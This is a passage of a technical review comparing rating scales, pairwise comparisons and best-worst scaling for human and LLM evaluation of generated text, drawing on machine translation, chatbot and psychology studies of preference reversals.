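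If the better system wins a share $p$ of comparisons without ties, the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

$$n = \frac{\left(0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The total number of ratings needed across both systems is about $31.4/d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the two systems' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. The table assumes that a comparison is exactly as noisy as the difference between two ratings.

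| Better system's win rate | Comparisons needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 994 |
| 60% | 194 | 245 |
| 75% | 29 | 35 |

Ratings did better in the earlier calculation with ten items. With only two systems, pairwise comparisons need about a fifth fewer judgments than ratings, because each comparison gives information about both systems. However, judges still read more texts in total when making comparisons.

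A format's sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect differences between systems, is separate from how often judges agree. If two judges each independently pick the better system's text 60% of the time, they agree on only 52% of pairs (a kappa of 0.04), yet 194 such judgments will usually reveal the better system. Judges can also agree on every pair when neither system is better overall, because each produces the better text half the time. Wolfert and Kucherenko found higher agreement for pairwise comparisons than for ratings of animated gestures, but both formats led to similar conclusions about which systems were better.

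### Fifteen years of changing formats in machine translation

WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, has switched between the two formats several times. In 2006 its judges scored fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. A year later Callison-Burch and colleagues reported that judges took longer and agreed less when scoring translations than when ranking them. WMT then moved to *relative ranking*, in which a judge puts five translations of the same sentence in order.

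In 2016 WMT's organisers tried *direct assessment*, in which a judge gives one translation a score from 0 to 100. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reports that the resulting ranking of systems correlated strongly with the ranking from relative ranking. Direct assessment also showed how good each system was, which a ranking can't do, and it became the standard in 2017. So a decline in judges' consistency wasn't the reason WMT gave up relative ranking.

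As the systems improved, direct assessment wrongly placed good human translations below machine output, according to Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. In 2021 WMT introduced a method called MQM, in which professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. The analyst calculates the score from the errors, so the translators don't have to interpret a numerical scale.

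Song and colleagues tested whether comparing would help here too. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three translators judged each text in all three ways. For each language pair, the researchers picked five pairs of systems that an automatic metric couldn't clearly separate.

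| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Song and colleagues calculated alpha fairly by first converting every translator's scores into a winner or a tie. Translators agreed most when they marked errors side by side, but this method detected no more differences than marking one translation at a time. Agreement was barely higher for simple comparisons than for marking one translation at a time, yet simple comparisons detected the most differences and cost about a third less. Song and colleagues warn that simple comparisons may miss subtle differences because they produce so many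 ties, but their significance tests don't support this. The study covered only ten pairs of systems, too few to be sure that a method that detects 8 differences is better than one that detects 6.

Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When the same error occurred in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words in 27% of cases when they saw the translations separately and 67.5% when they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

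About half of this gain also appeared for pairs of translations that nobody had seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpens translators' standards in general. But the single-translation data came from 2023 and the rest from 2024, so the translators may just have had more practice.

### More significant differences, but also more judgments

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-written text: Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to people, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions that identified one image from a set. In the comparisons, judges moved a slider towards the text they thought was better, and moved it further when their preference was stronger.

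The experiment on Wikipedia texts had 300 ratings and 300 comparisons. The forecasts had 484 ratings and 1,210 comparisons, and the image descriptions had 896 ratings and 3,136 comparisons.

| Texts and quality | Significant differences, ratings | Significant differences, comparisons | Signal per judgment, comparisons ÷ ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 2.9 |
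| Wikipedia, fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.7 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 1.0 |
| Forecasts, readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.9 |
| Image descriptions, clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 2.4 |
| Image descriptions, fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 1.6 |

The last column corrects for the number of judgments. Belz and Kow report an F ratio for each experiment, which is the variation between systems divided by the variation within them. The ratio is about 1 when the systems don't differ. When they do, the excess over 1 grows in proportion to the number of judgments, so dividing the excess by that number gives the signal per judgment. For the forecasts, the calculation uses 938 comparisons because the published degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included only that many.

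Pairwise comparisons of forecasts found nine or ten more significant differences than ratings did, but only because they used more judgments. Comparisons of image descriptions still found more differences after a correction for the number of judgments. However, the judges who rated these descriptions used an unmarked slider so differently that clarity scores depended more on the judge than on the system. The analysts could have subtracted these differences between judges, since every judge rated the same number of texts from each system. The judges agreed on the order of the systems for fluency about as well when they rated (Kendall's W of 0.68) as when they compared (0.65).

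The Wikipedia experiment is the cleanest, with ten students and 300 judgments in each format, but its results are mixed. Students who compared texts agreed with each other more about clarity (0.72, versus 0.54 for ratings) and were more consistent when they repeated their own clarity judgments. For fluency, ratings did slightly better on every measure. Belz and Kow suggest that clarity is harder to judge when a text is seen alone. The comparisons also always set a system's text against the human original, which may have affected the results.

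*RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) combines the formats by having people score several texts for the same input together, on a continuous scale. It reports significantly more consistent ratings than with traditional methods. Because RankME changes both the scale and what the judge sees, we can't tell which change helped. The method also has limits when systems are close. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a text generation contest that used RankME to collect 4,239 rankings of five texts for naturalness, or over 42,000 ordered pairs. The rankings showed a clear winner but couldn't separate the next 13 systems.

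### Five ways to test a chatbot

A chatbot can give good individual replies and still be tiresome to talk to because it repeats itself. Comparing single replies misses this, while rating whole conversations depends on how each judge uses the scale. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, proposed showing judges two complete conversations and asking, for example, which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. They tried several wordings of each question and kept the ones that produced the most agreement. They also found that the method works on *self-chats*, in which a chatbot talks to itself. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes using self-chats to make decisions during development, because people don't have to hold the conversations.

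*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with four others. It tested BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, against three variants: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one without the final training on dialogue (fine-tuning). Crowdworkers judged which chatbot they preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The table shows the full BlenderBot's win rates, averaged over the three questions. For the two methods that show one chatbot at a time, the win rate is how often scores sampled for BlenderBot were higher than scores sampled for the variant.

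| Method | No minimum length | Fewer parameters | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two replies at every turn | 79% | 53% | 90% |
| Compare two conversations | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| Compare two self-chats | 79% | 56% | 64% |
| Judge each reply, yes or no | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Rate the conversation from 1 to 5 | 61% | 63% | 71% |

A different format worked best for each difference between the chatbots. Comparing individual replies was best at detecting a lack of fine-tuning, probably because a reply that makes no sense is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Rating whole conversations was best at detecting a difference in size, which was the hardest to detect. It was also better than comparing whole conversations at detecting a lack of fine-tuning.

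These win rates somewhat favour comparisons of replies, because a conversation counts as a win if BlenderBot wins most of its turns. On the preference question, BlenderBot won 82% of turns after the first against the variant without fine-tuning, but 93% of conversations. Smith and colleagues also chose which turns to count by checking which choice separated the chatbots best. Win rates don't reflect the time each method takes. Based on the reported hours, each rated conversation took about 4 minutes and answered all three questions, while each comparison of two conversations took about 1 minute. But when Smith and colleagues estimated the hours of work needed for a significant result, the pattern was roughly the same as for win rates.

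The first column shows why a format can be sensitive without being valid. Workers can easily see which of two replies is longer when they appear side by side, and they often justified choosing BlenderBot with words such as "detailed" and "information". This sensitivity to length is misleading unless users want longer replies. In *JudgmentBench*, removing the advantage of length greatly changed the lawyers' choices. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly warns that making a ranking of translation systems more stable could move it further from the true one.

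Ratings of the same chatbot depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were available, so Smith and colleagues had to test all four chatbots at the same time. A developer who compares this month's average rating with last month's could mistake a change of workers for an improvement in the chatbot.

### Best-worst scaling

Judges can also compare more than two items at a time. In *best-worst scaling*, they see a small set, usually of four, and pick the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. The usual score is

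$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best} - \text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared rating scales with best-worst scaling on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Twenty crowdworkers rated how positive each term was on a scale from −4 to 4, and others picked the most and least positive terms from sets of four. Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set, so the total number of answers was the same in both formats.

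Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured reliability by splitting the answers into random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. The rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers as ratings to reach 0.95. They didn't measure time, and choosing the best and worst of four terms is more work than rating one. If it takes more than 3.3 times as long, ratings reach the same reliability in less time. Workers changed their rating in 37% of cases when they saw a term again, by 1.27 points on average, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't run this test for best-worst scaling.

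A more serious problem with the split is that both halves contain the same sets of four, answered by different workers. A mildly positive term that happens to share its sets with very positive ones will score too low in both halves, and this shared error makes the scores look more reliable than they are. If every worker judged perfectly, the two halves would correlate at 1, but with new sets drawn for the second half, eight per term, the correlation would be only about 0.90.

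This could explain why the study found a reliability of 0.79 for best-worst scaling but only 0.17 for ratings on 83 positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". If these phrases are about equally positive, the effect of which items each phrase happened to be grouped with can easily outweigh the real differences between them. That would raise the reliability of best-worst scaling but not of ratings. The two formats' scores had a correlation of 0.93 over all terms but −0.05 for these phrases, which would be surprising if best-worst scaling had measured them well. Analysts can reduce the problem by using a model that accounts for the other items in each set, as the Bradley-Terry model does for pairs.

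Later researchers often cite the result without this caveat. For example, *You are an expert annotator* (2024) repeats that best-worst scaling gives more consistent annotations than rating scales.

### Can averaging ratings reverse a preference?

Most researchers who rate generated text collect scores from 1 to 5, known as *Likert ratings*, and average them for each system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this can rank two systems in the wrong order even if the annotator is perfectly consistent. They treat the value of a text to an annotator as a number, its *utility*, and assume the annotator prefers the system whose texts have the higher average utility. A Likert rating rounds the utility to a whole number, which may favor one system.

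Suppose an annotator rates each story by rounding its utility up to the next whole number. Every story from system X has a utility of 3.9 and gets a 4. Half of system Y's stories have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4, and the other half have a utility of 4.1 and get a 5. X is better on average (3.9 versus 3.6), but Y gets the higher average rating (4.5 versus 4). Rounding adds 0.9 to Y's average and only 0.1 to X's, and this difference of 0.8 is larger than the true gap of 0.3.

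The mathematics is right, but the example works only if the annotator makes no random errors. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of half a point before rounding, some of X's stories get a 5 and some of Y's get a 3. The averages become about 4.4 for X and 4.1 for Y, which is the correct order. Real ratings vary at least this much. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, different people's ratings of the same term had a standard deviation of 0.81 points on average. Rounding is therefore unlikely to reverse many results when researchers average ratings from a varied group of judges.

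Unequal steps between ratings are harder to dismiss, because collecting more judgments doesn't average them out. An annotator may feel that the step from 1 to 2 is far larger than the step from 4 to 5. In a survey cited by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 31 of 38 papers treated the steps on Likert scales as equal, and only one justified doing so. Suppose system X's stories all get a 4, while nine in ten of system Y's get a 5 and the tenth is unreadable and gets a 1. Y has the higher average (4.6), but a publisher might well prefer X. Comparisons would also favor Y, which would win 90% of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky likewise point out that a system can win most comparisons and still be worse because it sometimes fails badly.

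Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales with examples of the best and worst possible output, to address unequal steps and judges who use the same scale differently. But open-ended writing has no single best output to show, and Belz and Kow's results with an unmarked slider showed that a continuous scale alone isn't enough.

One proposed method for such tasks has each annotator read several texts from two systems and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is the better writer. Ninety crowdworkers used this method and Likert ratings to judge stories by people and by four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. The versions, from smallest to largest, were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Each worker read five stories per source. Significance levels are in brackets.

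| First source against second | Chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Ada | 58% (10% level) | 0.82 (1% level) |
| Babbage, Ada | 69% (1% level) | 0.64 (1% level) |
| Curie, Babbage | 63% (1% level) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci, Curie | 58% (1% level) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human, Davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 (10% level) |

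Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected that larger versions would beat smaller ones, people would beat Ada, and neither people nor Davinci would be preferred over the other. Accepting results at the 10% level, they counted five out of five expectations matched by the new method and two by ratings. At the usual 5% level, the new method matches four, because its preference for people over Ada is no longer significant, and ratings match three, because the unexpected preference for Davinci over people is no longer significant either.

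The ratings also put all four expected differences in the right direction, so they seem less sensitive rather than reversed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject this explanation because, they say, their tests had almost full power to detect the differences they observed. With that much power, the tests should have found the gaps between Curie and Babbage and between Davinci and Curie significant, but they did not.

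## How often do ratings and comparisons of the same AI outputs disagree?

Ratings and comparisons can rank two chatbots in the same order and still disagree about many individual pairs of answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, whether the judges were people or a language model.

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early language model with seven billion parameters. People judged 500 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others picked the better answer in each pair or declared the two equal, an option labeled "Use Sparingly". Each answer's final rating is the average of three people's ratings, rounded to a whole number, and each pair's final comparison is the majority choice of three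 people.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

### What the 60% consists of

A *format disagreement* is a pair of outputs that ratings order one way and a comparison orders another way or marks as a tie. It is a *reversal* if the two formats produce different winners. The next table shows how often each occurs in the human labels and in about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

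| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Match when both formats pick a winner | 66% | 62% |
| Match expected by chance | 33% | 38% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.06 |

People's ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in one pair in seven, compared with the one in five expected by chance. In about three-quarters of the disagreements between the two formats, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. Overall, the formats agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

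Many of the ties in the ratings come from rounding. Averages of three ratings can differ by a third of a point, but rounding hides most differences that small. If the differences between averages are roughly normally distributed, leaving the averages unrounded would have reduced the ties from 41% to about 15%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo could not declare a tie in the comparisons because its prompt required it to pick one of the two responses. Bansal and colleagues instead showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This happened in 47% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choices. These ties therefore show that the model's choice was unstable, not that it found the responses equally good. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

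### How much would two panels disagree anyway?

Some of this disagreement would remain even if both groups had used the same format. The human ratings and comparisons came from different people, so a mismatch may reflect differences between the people, differences between the formats or random error. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as showing disagreement "even when collected from the same annotators", but only the language model gave both ratings and comparisons.

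One example shows that a small difference in scores or votes can make ratings and comparisons disagree. The instruction was to write a question about how often an event happens. Raters gave the first answer 6, 7 and 5, which averages 6, and the second 7, 6 and 7, which rounds to 7. People who compared the two answers preferred the first by two votes to one. The rounded ratings would have tied if one rater had given the second answer a point less, and the two formats would have agreed if one voter who preferred the first answer had switched.

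Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other on comparisons, by checking one person's choice against the majority of three others. They gave half credit when only one side declared a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. By this measure, switching formats produced no more disagreement than asking another person.

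That baseline is slightly too low, because two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and a single person. Two panels that both compared answers would score about 67% under the normal model used earlier, if single judges declare ties as often as panels do. The difference in format could explain the remaining gap of 4 percentage points, but that gap is small next to the 33% of credit that two panels would lose even if both made comparisons.

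In another test from the same study, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two answers shown together, and compared the resulting order with the order from separate ratings. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, although both came from ratings. They suggest that judges attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Random error could also explain much of the disagreement, which could be tested by having a new panel repeat the separate ratings.

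Annotators of AI outputs often agree only weakly, even when they use the same format. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a quadratically weighted kappa between annotators of 0.268 for comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for preferences derived from ratings in HelpSteer2. The datasets contain different answers, so these figures don't show which format is better, but such low agreement within each format makes strong agreement between formats unlikely.

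### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave both tasks to the same people, which removed the difference between groups. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. The students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, with two students judging each pair. They rated each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they chose the better answer or neither, and said how much better it was.

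The two formats were about equally reliable. On the original answers, the weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. These figures aren't directly comparable, so Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned each student's ratings into a winner or a tie. The first three columns below come from their strict and soft agreement rates.

| Labels compared | Match | Tie on one side only | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
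|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |

A student's ratings and comparisons agreed with each other better than two students' judgments did in either format. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the quadratically weighted kappa between human ratings and comparisons is about 0.2. The difference between the studies is probably due in part to the same students working in both formats, and the studies also used different answers.

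Dsouza and Kovatchev nevertheless conclude that the formats "may be measuring different underlying phenomena", partly because agreement across formats was weaker than agreement within them once they dropped the pairs on which the two students were furthest apart. On the full data, agreement across formats was stronger. Dropping those pairs raised kappa to 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons, but only to 0.56 across formats. Removing disputed items inflates agreement between judges, but it does much less to remove a single student's inconsistencies.

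There is better evidence for a difference between the formats in another of their results. When they pooled the four preferences for each pair, two from each format, alpha was 0.40. Four labels can be matched up in six ways:

- the two comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40
- the two sets of ratings, with a kappa of 0.38
- each student's rating and comparison, which gives two matches with a kappa of 0.50
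- one student's rating and the other's comparison, which gives two matches with no reported kappa

If alpha is roughly the average of all six, the missing value is about 0.31. Agreement between two students would then be about 0.39 when they use the same format and 0.31 when they use different ones. Dividing 0.31 by 0.39 corrects for noise and gives about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two formats measure exactly the same shared sense of quality. This rough estimate, based on rounded figures, suggests that the formats measure similar but not identical things.

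No student repeated a task in the same format, so the study can't show how much of the 40% within-person mismatch came from changing the format. Zhao and colleagues' specialists, who had more expertise than these students, gave a different answer in 7% to 22% of cases when they compared the same paintings again.

The same gap affects a finding about which items were hard to judge. Two students' ratings differed by three or more points on 9.8% of items, and their graded comparisons differed by that much on 13%. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was only 0.25, which Dsouza and Kovatchev take as evidence that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But with only two judges per item, chance largely decides which items look disputed. If every pair had the same 13% chance of a large disagreement, a second round of comparisons by new people would flag only about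 13% of the pairs disputed in the first round.

### Rating and choosing in one sitting

Ratings and comparisons agree much better when people give both in the same task. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then chose the better one on a six-point scale without a midpoint. The final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

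The published percentages imply that ratings and comparisons both produced a winner in about 66% of pairs, both produced a tie in 15%, and only one produced a tie in 20%. (A tie in the comparisons means the annotators' preferences averaged about zero.) People who have just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 are unlikely to choose the lower-rated one, so the high correlation partly reflects their wish to be consistent. The researchers also discarded outlying preferences before calculating the correlation.

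Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% had an overall preference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than a five-point scale. However, their procedure can turn guesses into a preference. If three people see no difference and each picks "slightly better" for one side at random, all three pick the same side 25% of the time. Some pairs had five annotators, and the researchers kept the three most similar answers. If all five guess this way, at least three always pick the same side, so the result is always a preference.

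### Why close pairs dominate

Even if both formats measure the same quality, they will often disagree about pairs that are close. Suppose each format independently picks the better answer with probability $p$ and there are no ties. The chance of a reversal is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If the answers are equally good, $p$ is 50% and half of the pairs are reversals. The share falls to 36% if $p$ is 76%, and to 4% if $p$ is 98%. In a dataset where half of the pairs have equally good answers and the other half have a $p$ of 98%, 27% of all pairs are reversals, and 93% of those reversals involve equally good answers.

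Bansal and colleagues' data fit this pattern. The two answers' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats chose the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they chose opposite winners. The people who compared answers also split their votes more evenly on pairs where the formats disagreed. Close pairs were probably common throughout the study, because both answers always came from the same small model.

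Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how the closeness of answers affects consistency in pairwise comparisons alone. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, either from six models of very different ability or all from one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Language model judges compared every pair in both orders. The judges were inconsistent about three times as often when all the answers came from one model. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. For human judges, the rate reached 33%. A study that uses such close pairs to compare ratings with pairwise comparisons will therefore find many mismatches, even if the format itself has no effect.

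Mismatches on pairs of nearly equal answers also matter less than others, since choosing the wrong answer does little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that, for language model judges, the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. Reports of disagreement between ratings and comparisons would be more useful if they gave separate rates for pairs with small and large quality gaps, using other judges to estimate the gaps.

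### Results with other model judges

Studies of stronger model judges report fewer reversals but still many ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 both scored and compared answers from six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. For the first turn of each conversation, its scores and comparisons agreed on 70% of 1,138 pairs, and on 97% of the pairs where both picked a winner. So about 28% of pairs were tied in only one format, and the two formats picked opposite winners in about 2%. Two people comparing the same answers agreed on only 63% of pairs, or 81% excluding ties. GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed far more often on Alpaca's answers, probably because those were closer in quality, though the prompts and scales also differed.

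In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B judge 10,800 pairs of answers and found that its scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of them. They describe a conflict as a lower-scored answer winning the comparison, but their formula also counts pairs that tie in one format but not the other, so the share of reversals must be smaller. They also balanced the data so that every score was equally common, which produces many easy pairs. They blame the conflicts largely on the coarse five-point scale. When they had the model score on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability, the conflict rate fell to 14.9%.

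A finer rating scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge doesn't use the extra points. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, yet it gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When it compared answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed ties. With a judge like this, most disagreements between ratings and comparisons will be cases where the scores tie but the direct comparison picks a winner.

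When two outputs get the same score but a comparison favors one, the scale may have missed a real difference or the comparison may be a guess, depending on the material. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot has used its knowledge of a user appropriately. Each of its 403 pairs has a known better answer. Five language models gave both answers the same score in 35.9% of cases, scored the better answer higher in 63.0%, and scored it lower in 1.1%. When comparing the answers directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. Even if they were right in every case where the scores differed, they must also have been right in at least 69% of the tied cases, so the comparisons captured real differences that the scores had missed.

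*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite with two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores of the two sets of answers did not differ significantly, but the models still picked winners when they had to choose. For many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Repeating comparisons in both orders is an easy way to check pairs with tied scores. There is little reason to overrule the tie if the winner keeps changing, and even a stable winner may reflect a consistent bias rather than a real difference.

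## Why can the same person rate one option higher and choose the other?

A judge who rates B above A and then chooses A may have made a mistake in one of the two tasks. People answer inconsistently even when the question stays the same. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. In one series, each gamble carried a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. One person always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents, but sometimes accepted and sometimes refused when it was in between.

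Noise like this produces reversals in both directions, and averaging many judgments removes it. Other reversals are systematic. If people weigh an option's qualities differently when rating than when choosing, more data will only make the two conflicting results more certain.

A person could rate one option higher and choose the other because ratings and comparisons differ in the kind of answer the judge gives (a number or a choice) and in how many options the judge sees at once (one or two). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes these two differences and reviews evidence that either one alone can reverse people's preferences.

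### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

The best-known reversals come from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired a safe gamble with a risky one that was worth about the same on average. For example, the safe gamble might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the risky one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose a gamble from each pair and later named a price for each gamble on its own, either the least they would sell it for or the most they would pay to play it.

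| Experiment | Chose safe, priced risky higher | Chose risky, priced safe higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 43% | 3% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 27% | 13% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 32% | 5% |

If people made errors equally often in both tasks, the two columns would match. Even if one task is noisier, errors that favour neither gamble should leave the majority on the same side in both. In the third experiment, students chose the safe gamble 57% of the time but priced it higher only 30% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the students made each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, before playing for money.

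Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between gambles have no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 more than the gambles were worth for the risky gambles and 7 cents less for the safe ones.

The economists Grether and Plott expected the effect to disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted when they tested it in 1979. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report it among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

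Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether noise in people's choices could cause these reversals. They had people choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts of money, and worked out the gamble's value from the amount at which people switched. Most of the reversals disappeared when they used these values, but the usual reversals returned strongly when the same people stated the values directly. Repetition can therefore remove the noise from people's choices, but it doesn't make those choices agree with the prices people state.

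Pricing a gamble in dollars differs from rating it from 1 to 7, however. Lichtenstein and Slovic found earlier that ratings of a gamble's attractiveness, like choices, depend mostly on the chance of winning, while prices depend mostly on the amounts of money. On this evidence, ratings and choices of gambles should agree better with each other than either does with prices.

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), whose work Hsee and colleagues describe, compared ratings with choices more directly. People who chose one of several products tended to favour cheap ones, such as a Goldstar microwave oven for 139 dollars, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better brands, such as a Panasonic for 179 dollars. Both groups saw all the products at once, so the reversal must come from the kind of answer they gave.

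### A change of weights

In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose. They called this the *prominence principle*. It is a case of *contingent weighting*, in which the weights depend on the task. One of their experiments concerned two candidates for a job as a production engineer:

| | Technical score | Human relations score |
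|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most people who chose between the two candidates picked A. Others saw the same table with one score missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally good. Their numbers typically implied that they would have preferred B.

Suppose people judge each candidate by a weighted average, where $w$ is the weight on the technical score:

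$$\text{overall score} = w \times \text{technical} + (1-w) \times \text{human relations}$$

If $w$ is 0.75 when people choose, A scores 83.5 and B scores 81.25, so they choose A. If $w$ falls to 0.5 when they rate, A scores 81 and B scores 84.5, so they rate B higher. The two scores are equal when $w$ is about 0.65.

Now add a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to the difference between the candidates, drawn afresh for each task. The two kinds of reversal would then occur this often:

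| Weight on technical score | Choose A, rate B higher | Choose B, rate A higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 in both tasks | 22% | 22% |
| 0.75 when choosing, 0.5 when rating | 51% | 8% |

With the same weights, reversals are equally common in both directions, and pooling a hundred people's answers will almost certainly put A first in both formats. With different weights, it will almost certainly put A first in the choices and B first in the ratings. The lopsided pattern in the second row resembles the results for gambles.

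The experiment with the job candidates supports this account of ratings only indirectly, because filling in a missing score isn't the same as rating. In 1993 Fischer and Hawkins extended the principle to a broader contrast between qualitative tasks, such as choosing, and quantitative ones, such as setting a monetary value. They counted graded comparisons, in which people judge how strongly they prefer one option to another, as qualitative. If they are right, people should give the most important attribute about as much extra weight in graded comparisons as in simple choices.

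### Seeing one option or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the kind of answer the same and changed only what people saw. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw one of two dictionaries (*separate evaluation*) and others saw both (*joint evaluation*). Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, gives the average prices:

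| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
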